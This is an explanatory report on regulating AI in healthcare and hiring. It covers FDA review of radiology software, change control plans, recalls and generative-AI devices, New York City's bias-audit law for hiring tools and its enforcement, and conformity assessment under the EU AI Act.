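The American College of Radiology notes that the FDA commonly recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study for software that helps doctors read scans. Several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, and the maker compares the readings. The result can differ a good deal from that of a test of the software alone. Suppose radiologists catch 80 of 100 cancers unaided and the software catches 90. If the radiologists dismiss many of its correct flags, they may catch only 83 with its help. A test of the software alone would suggest a gain of ten cancers, but the gain in practice would be three. These studies are expensive, and radiologists who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they do at the end of a long shift.

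### Changing a model after clearance

A maker that retrains its model may need a new clearance, because the change could affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get permission for planned changes in advance. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

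In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan have three parts. It applies to all three routes. The tuberculosis company from the earlier examples might write something like this:

| Part of the plan | The company's text |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model to read images from two more makes of X-ray machine |
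| Method for developing, testing and releasing it | Test the new version once, on patients from no earlier test. Release it only if the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is at least 85%, for women and men separately |
| Likely impact | Training on the new images could harm performance on the old machines, so repeat the test on those |

The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the company can then make the change without another application. Makers of devices with premarket approval generally have to file a supplement for each change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, they don't need one for a change that follows an authorised plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Plans also include performance requirements and rules on labelling or notifying users.

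This arrangement suits machine learning because a model can improve with more data, and a maker that has to reapply each time may leave a known fault in place. But nobody at the FDA reads the test results for an update before patients are exposed to it, so a great deal depends on how precisely the plan defines the test. A plan that only requires that "performance will not be meaningfully worse than in the previous version" would allow performance to decline gradually over successive updates, as it can along a chain of predicates, and would let the company decide what counts as meaningful after seeing the results. A fixed minimum performance for each patient group avoids both problems, provided the company finds new test patients for each update.

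### The petition to skip a second review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a company that makes software for reading scans, asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) for four types of radiology software. Under the petition, a maker of triage software would need at least one earlier clearance for triage software. For the three types that detect or diagnose disease, one earlier clearance for any of them would be enough. Makers would still have to meet the special controls, train users, and follow a plan for monitoring the product after sale.

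By law, the petition would have been granted automatically if the FDA had not replied within 180 days. The agency denied it on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline.

Harrison.ai bases its case on the harm caused by delay. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that the US may be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than in Europe or Australia. In rural areas, a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread for a long time. The company describes software that looks for more than 100 findings at once, as a radiologist does. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. If each additional group of findings needs a separate reader study, a comprehensive product could take many years to reach American hospitals.

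A review that keeps out a good product also harms patients. The figures show that US hospitals use less AI than hospitals elsewhere, but they do not establish that the greater use elsewhere has made patients better off.

Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the FDA's 16-page reply in detail. The agency did not accept that one clearance shows a maker is competent to test its next product. Software that finds a suspicious spot needs a different kind of test from software that estimates whether a spot is cancer, and a maker may have done only one of them. The FDA also objected that it would be unable to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan.

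One of the legal grounds for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes in a device. According to the petition, radiologists can do this because they see the images themselves. The FDA replied that a doctor often can't tell whether the software is right about a particular patient. If the software flags a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also argued that the law did not allow it to grant the exemption.

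According to Carey, the FDA looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for similar software.

Harrison.ai paraphrases this passage differently, saying that it covers every submission makers *filed* and that performance testing was a reason in *most* cases. Carey's version counts only products that eventually satisfied the reviewers, leaving out any that the FDA turned down or the makers withdrew.

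The FDA takes the figure as evidence that experience with one product does not ensure a sound test of the next. Harrison.ai argues that a 100% failure rate among experienced companies suggests a problem with what the agency expects of them. The figure fits both explanations, since the companies may have been unprepared or the FDA's expectations may have been unclear.

A hold means that the FDA has stopped its review to ask for more information. It shows that the evidence is weak, but the device may still be good. As a screening test for bad devices, a hold that applies to every submission has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero, so it can't separate good devices from bad ones. Its effect depends on how the maker responded. Some makers may only have reanalysed the same data, which improved the submission but left the device unchanged. Others may have run a new test and had to report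 a lower figure, which at least gave buyers better information. Others may have retrained the model or dropped a claim they couldn't support, and only these changes altered what patients received.

The published accounts don't give the number in each group. Harrison.ai complains that the FDA does not systematically track how often makers remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to the agency's questions. The company wants this count because it suspects that useful features are being lost, but the count would also be the best available measure of how many unsupported claims the review stops. Without it, the holds are good evidence that reviewers find faults in tests, but much weaker evidence of how often those faults would have hurt anyone.

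Most comments on the petition opposed it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) recognised "legitimate challenges" in the current system but called the proposed exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans to get some of what Harrison.ai wanted. The company replied that such plans do not reduce the evidence that a product that detects many findings needs in the first place. It would prefer the FDA to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, accept more data from other countries, and count time saved for doctors as a benefit.

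### Recalls

If review worked perfectly, makers would seldom have to recall a device soon after clearance. In a medical device recall, the maker may take the product back or correct it where it is, for example with a software update.

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 a delay or loss of function. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

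The 43% can mislead because it is a share of recall events, and one device can account for many. Many of the devices were also new, and a device cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by 2024. Lee and colleagues used a method that allows for the shorter follow-up of newer devices, and estimated that makers recall 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that. The yearly rate therefore falls from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then to about 0.9%. Recalls are more common early on, which suggests that some faults could have been found before clearance.

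Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation as for devices whose summaries reported some. If makers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, for example, they would have recalled about 10% of the others.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled by their makers. Both studies started from the FDA's public list and cover mostly the same devices, so the second is closer to a reanalysis than an independent confirmation.

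| Type of device | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

The first two rows show a recall rate three times as high for devices without a clinical study, but the last two rows suggest that hardware faults could explain the difference. A scanner with built-in AI has cables, motors and a power supply, and its maker may recall it for faults unrelated to the model. If such devices also tend to have no clinical study of the AI, recall rates would differ even if studies had no effect.

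Suppose makers recall 12.1% of devices with hardware and 2.1% of those without, whether or not the devices had a study. To produce the observed recall rates, about 57% of the devices without a study would need to include hardware (for a rate of 7.8%), compared with only about 5% of the devices with a study (for a rate of 2.6%). That split is very uneven, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap.

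Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other characteristics at once to estimate hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two kinds of device are recalled over time. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, the ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with a slightly lower risk, no difference, or a risk more than three times as high. The researchers still count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. The evidence is much stronger for devices with hardware, which had a ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66).

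They also estimated the chance that a typical device, a radiology product with hardware and no reported safety problems, would be recalled within a year. The estimate was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information was missing. The three intervals overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high for the same reason as the raw figures in the table.

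The adjusted figure may be too low because Ren and colleagues' model also includes problems that users and makers reported after the device went on sale. Suppose a maker skips a clinical study, doctors then report that the device is misleading, and the maker recalls it. The missing study caused the recall, but adjusting for the doctors' reports attributes it to the reports instead. Also, 43 recalls are very few for a model with more than 30 variables, and some results are hard to interpret. Devices that only the FDA may review had a slightly lower recall rate than those that an accredited outside reviewer may handle (4.1% against 5.5%), but their estimated hazard of recall was higher after adjustment, with a hazard ratio of 1.67 (0.86 to 5.05).

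In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that they sell more units, so more users can notice a fault, or that they have larger departments for handling complaints. A company may also have few recalls because it doesn't investigate complaints.

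Devices with no reported clinical study appear to be recalled more often, and the studies themselves may account for some of the difference, though nobody has shown how much. Comparing software-only products with each other would help, but only 14 of the 664 in this data were recalled.

Some faults rarely lead to a recall. When software misses a tumour, the patient goes home and may seem healthy for years. Unequal accuracy is even harder to notice. Suppose a product catches 90% of sick men but 80% of sick women, and each of 100 clinics sees ten sick women a year. Together the clinics miss 100 more women a year than they would if the product worked as well for women as for men, but that is only one extra missed case per clinic. No clinic has enough cases to detect the pattern, and the maker receives at most a few complaints.

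Lee and colleagues sorted recalls by causes such as diagnostic errors, loss of function and physical hazards. Even if a maker recalled a product because it worked badly for one group, the recall would be listed under diagnostic errors and could not be distinguished from the others there. Low recall rates are therefore not evidence that a device is equally accurate for everyone.

Recalls are more informative about how people use a device. Ren and colleagues found that the most common type of problem among 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, was that users did not use the software as the maker expected. They suggest this may happen when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those of its original tests. A test on stored images would not reveal such a problem. However, the link between reported problems and recalls is partly circular, because some of the reports are notices from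 the maker announcing a correction.

### Trials of patient outcomes

A device can be accurate and never need a recall, yet still not benefit patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence of benefit for all 1,357 devices.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
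| Trial measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and most of the 34 measured accuracy or another proxy for patients' health. Nine trials reported results by subgroup, including three that reported them by race or ethnicity.

The true number of trials is probably higher. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial the summaries don't mention, including any that began after clearance. They also point out that the FDA may hold evidence the public can't see. But even if they missed nine out of ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have no trials.

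This doesn't mean every device needs a trial that measures deaths. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain emergency die, and triage software might cut this to 9% by getting their scans read sooner. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nearly three-quarters of the 34 trials enrolled fewer than 500 people in total. A good accuracy test may be enough for software that only measures the size of an organ, because doctors already know what to do with the measurement.

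The gap matters more for software that changes what doctors do, such as an alert that prompts treatment. Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic sepsis model before an independent test showed how many cases it missed. Makers currently have little reason to find out whether a cleared device works in practice, because a bad result could ruin the product and they already have the clearance that a good result would support. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A maker could then start selling a device based on accuracy tests but would have a reason to test it in practice.

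### Devices built on generative AI

Devices that write text or hold a conversation are harder to review than those that flag an X-ray, because their outputs vary and nobody can list all the right answers in advance. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate them, with 26 questions for public comment by 19 October. The paper is not legally binding. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the discussion paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do everything it describes, especially after a device is on sale. Taylor reported that the FDA plans to draft formal guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

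The paper starts with a way to rank risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Software that drafts a leaflet on healthy eating would rank low on both, while the FDA would presumably ask for much more evidence for software that prescribes a heart drug without a doctor, which would rank high on both. Tighter controls may also make sense when patients use the software themselves, because they are less likely than doctors to recognise a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

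The FDA's approach to testing devices before sale draws on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests away from patients, and its maker would then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. The clinical step matters because exam results are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Examiners can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions on heart disease will also notice when a patient's letter mentions chest pain in passing, but a model with the same score might miss it.

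The paper also covers foundation models, the general-purpose models that many companies build products on. A supplier might file confidential information about its model with the FDA once, in a master file that device makers could refer to. This would save work, but a supplier can update its model at any time, and one update could change every device built on it. Each device maker would then have to repeat its tests or insist on keeping the old version.

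Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. A good argument for this is that no test before release can cover everything patients will type into a chatbot. But in April the agency had cited the limits of monitoring after sale as a reason for refusing Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The two positions are compatible if the FDA keeps its review and sets the terms of the monitoring itself. The petition would have left those terms largely to makers.

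The monitoring would have to be much better than the present system of complaints and recalls, which is poor at finding missed cases and worse at showing whether they are more common in some groups than in others. A maker could, for example, have doctors check a random sample of outputs each month, including those that raised no concern, and report the errors by group. As in the Utah pilots, a small sample would miss rare errors. Comparing groups would require a much larger sample and funding to review it.

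More than 500 comments had come in by November, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a medical device. Where the legal definition ends could matter as much as the tests, because software outside it needs no premarket review.

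## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

US employers can use a hiring tool without anything like FDA clearance, but in New York City they must first get an independent audit and publish how often the tool favours each sex and race. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

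### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote detailed rules for it. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion.

The law applies only if the tool's output largely guides or replaces human judgement. The rules define this narrowly, so the employer has to rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law covers an employer who gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not an employer who gives the score 30% and one interview 40%.

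The audit can be at most a year old. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women.

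The employer then posts a summary on its website with the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

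Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. The city's rules include a sample audit of a "culture fit" score, in which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool without violating the law, though it might violate other laws against discrimination.

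Those other laws may be losing force. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against hiring practices with unequal effects. She used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that protection.

### The ratio, and the people it leaves out

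Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Under 1978 guidelines, US agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't establish whether an employer has discriminated.

If the tool also assessed 50 applicants with no recorded sex and selected 10 of them, the audit would leave all 50 out of the calculation, although including them could change the result considerably.

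| Who the 50 are | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 / 100 = 50% | 40 / 100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 / 100 = 50% | 50 / 150 = 33% | 0.67 |
| All men | 60 / 150 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% | 1.00 |
| 10 selected men and 40 rejected women | 60 / 110 = 55% | 40 / 140 = 29% | 0.52 |

The rules require the employer to disclose that 50 people are missing, but not how many of them the tool selected, so a reader of the audit couldn't reproduce this table.

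A low ratio can also be due to chance. In another of the city's sample audits, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves the smallest groups with no published ratio.

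An impact ratio above 0.8 can hide a real gap when the groups are large. If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The ratio is also less sensitive when a tool selects nearly everyone. A tool that selects 95% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.95, yet it rejects women twice as often.

### What the required figures can't show

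An audit under this law can show a gap in selection rates in the recorded data, but not whether the tool picks good workers. For example, choosing accountants by lottery would not identify the good ones, but with enough applicants the impact ratios would all be close to 1. Burrows writes that federal civil rights law is concerned with whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't require the auditor to check this, or to compare error rates between groups.

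As with the audit of Barcelona's employment agency, the figures also can't show whether a gap comes from the tool, the mix of applicants or the way the employer advertised the job.

The law also requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every applicant over 55, or everyone who needs extra time because of a disability, and still have perfect ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Groves and colleagues (2024), which found that industry lobbying had helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the city's rules.

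For scoring tools, the median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

### Few employers have published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

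These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the law because interviews count for more in its hiring decisions. It may also have put the report somewhere hard to find, never have heard of the law, or have chosen not to publish its audit. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when the team contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

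Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The team calculated that the fines could reach at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, according to Wright and colleagues. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. This is testimony rather than a count, but the auditors have seen unpublished reports that outside researchers haven't.

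Selective publication could account for much of the difference. Suppose 100 employers get audits and 50 of the audits contain a low ratio. If only 10 of those 50 employers publish their audits, while 40 of the other 50 do, then 20% of the published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all audits.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on this subject, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

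| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits |
| Test data in place of records from real use | 16% of reports |

The 53% is a share of audits, while the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386 are a share of ratios, so the two figures need not conflict. The city's sample audit of a selection tool has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would have at least one low ratio. Many of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups. None of them came from comparisons by sex alone.

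Gerchick and colleagues tested how much the missing data could matter by calculating the lowest possible value of each ratio. They assumed that everyone whose race or sex was unknown belonged to the group in question and that the tool had selected none of them. In the example above, this would put the women's rate at 40 / 150 and their ratio at 0.53. Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers instead divided the applicants with missing data among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants.

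Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is deliberately extreme. But a less extreme assumption can also change the result. In the city's sample audit, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, and 250 people are missing from the calculation. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would drop below 0.8.

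Employers may use test data when they have too few real records, and the rules don't say how auditors should create them. Some audits used test data that can't measure how the tool treats real people. One used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

### Pooled data

Even an audit that uses real records may draw them mostly from other companies. The rules let a vendor combine data from many employers, and each employer can then rely on the same audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of hiring assessments sold by HireVue. Employers often set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a ratio calculated from pooled data may not match the ratio at any one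 of them.

Pooling can also cancel out opposite biases, for example if a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.50 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

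Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in real data from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022, before the New York law took effect. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

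The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of positions tested, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, even though the company says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

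Under US guidelines, adverse impact is judged job by job, so an employer with good results in a pooled audit could still have a legal problem with one position. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says the legal risk falls on the employer rather than the vendor (Dunham 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). But in a lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of hiring software, a federal judge has ruled that the vendor can be treated as an employer too.

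### The case for the law

Despite these faults, Local Law 144 created the first public data of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the audits only because the law made employers publish them. The figures are more detailed than those in most published studies of radiology products, which rarely give results by race. New York requires results for every combination of race and sex, though it does not require ratios for the smallest groups.

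Wright and colleagues accept that the law has made more information public, but conclude that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. Finding out would require knowing which employers use these tools and how they hired before.

Several of the faults look fairly easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city keep all the audits on one public website. They also want auditors to publish selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, and to measure gaps across the whole range of scores as well as at the median. A pass mark would be harder to get right, because if the city banned tools with impact ratios below 0.8, employers would have even more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

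### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (report 2024-N-6). The Comptroller described the enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city department that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. It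 hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Stricter enforcement would probably bring DCI more work, but its account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received few. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law when it passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was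 told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may also not know that a tool scored them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it would not study why it gets so few complaints, set up a process to look for unreported violations, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

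WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. The city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

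It is unclear whether these changes have led to any fines under Local Law 144, or whether Levine will reverse the decision not to look for unreported violations. That decision matters more than the quality of the reviews, because all 32 companies the department checked had published an audit. An employer that uses a covered tool and publishes nothing would still have little reason to expect an inspection.

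## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a company that sells a CV-screening tool in the EU to check the tool's data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight before the sale, but the company may do all the checking itself. New York City, by contrast, makes employers that use these tools hire an outside auditor, who only has to compare selection rates.

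Under the Act, a company whose tool scores job applications and recommends whom to interview is the provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, if that product needs an outside assessment. Much diagnostic software falls into this category. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, credit scoring, policing and employment (point 4). The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of an employment use.

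Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. But an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling, so a system that does this can't use the exemption.

A maker that uses the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system. A July 2026 amendment to the Act removed the summary of that reasoning from the public register. Authorities can still request the full version, but outsiders will find it harder to spot a maker that has wrongly exempted itself.

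Makers may also misclassify their systems by accident. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Munich tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft law and found 18% high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear. The Commission has since drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Meeting the requirements

| Article | What it requires | What the company might do |
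|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide before the test what share of qualified applicants the tool must recommend |
| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias | Check whether the past hires in the training data were mostly men |
| 12 | Keep automatic logs | Record each score and the version that produced it |
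| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | State the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
| 14 | Let people oversee the system | Let recruiters overrule a score or switch the tool off |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reword CVs and see whether the scores change |

Setting the pass mark before testing is good practice, and Article 9 makes it a legal duty. Article 14, which requires human oversight, is harder to satisfy in substance. If 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 20 CVs that the system scored highest, nobody has overseen the other 480 decisions.

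To look for bias by ethnicity, disability or religion, the company needs data that EU privacy law normally restricts. The new Article 4a lets it use such data if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company has to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a also allows but doesn't require employers to do this for the tools they use. The article is already in force, but the company still can't make applicants disclose their ethnicity, so the gaps in the data that weakened the New York audits will probably recur.

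### From the technical file to the register

The company then writes the technical file that Article 11 and Annex IV require. The file describes the tool's purpose and design, the data, the test results, the oversight measures and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment, which for a CV tool is the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its own file meets the requirements, and that the way it designed and monitors the tool matches the file. Finally, it declares "on its sole responsibility" that the tool complies (Annex VI, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*).

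The company signs the declaration of conformity under Article 47 and keeps it with the file for ten years. It affixes the CE mark under Article 48, in digital form for software, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database under Article 49. The mark on a CV tool is therefore the maker's own statement. If an outside body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears with the mark, so a buyer can tell whether one was involved.

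A later change can require a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole law, defines such changes as those that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. Makers can therefore describe future updates in advance, much as they can in an FDA change control plan, but no outsider approves the plan for a CV tool.

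### Which systems need an outside body

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. Article 43 determines who needs one:

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including employment, education and credit | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Optional |
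| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on that law |

Article 43(2) of the EU AI Act contains the rule for CV-screening tools. For biometric systems, the maker may choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, in which case a public authority takes that role.

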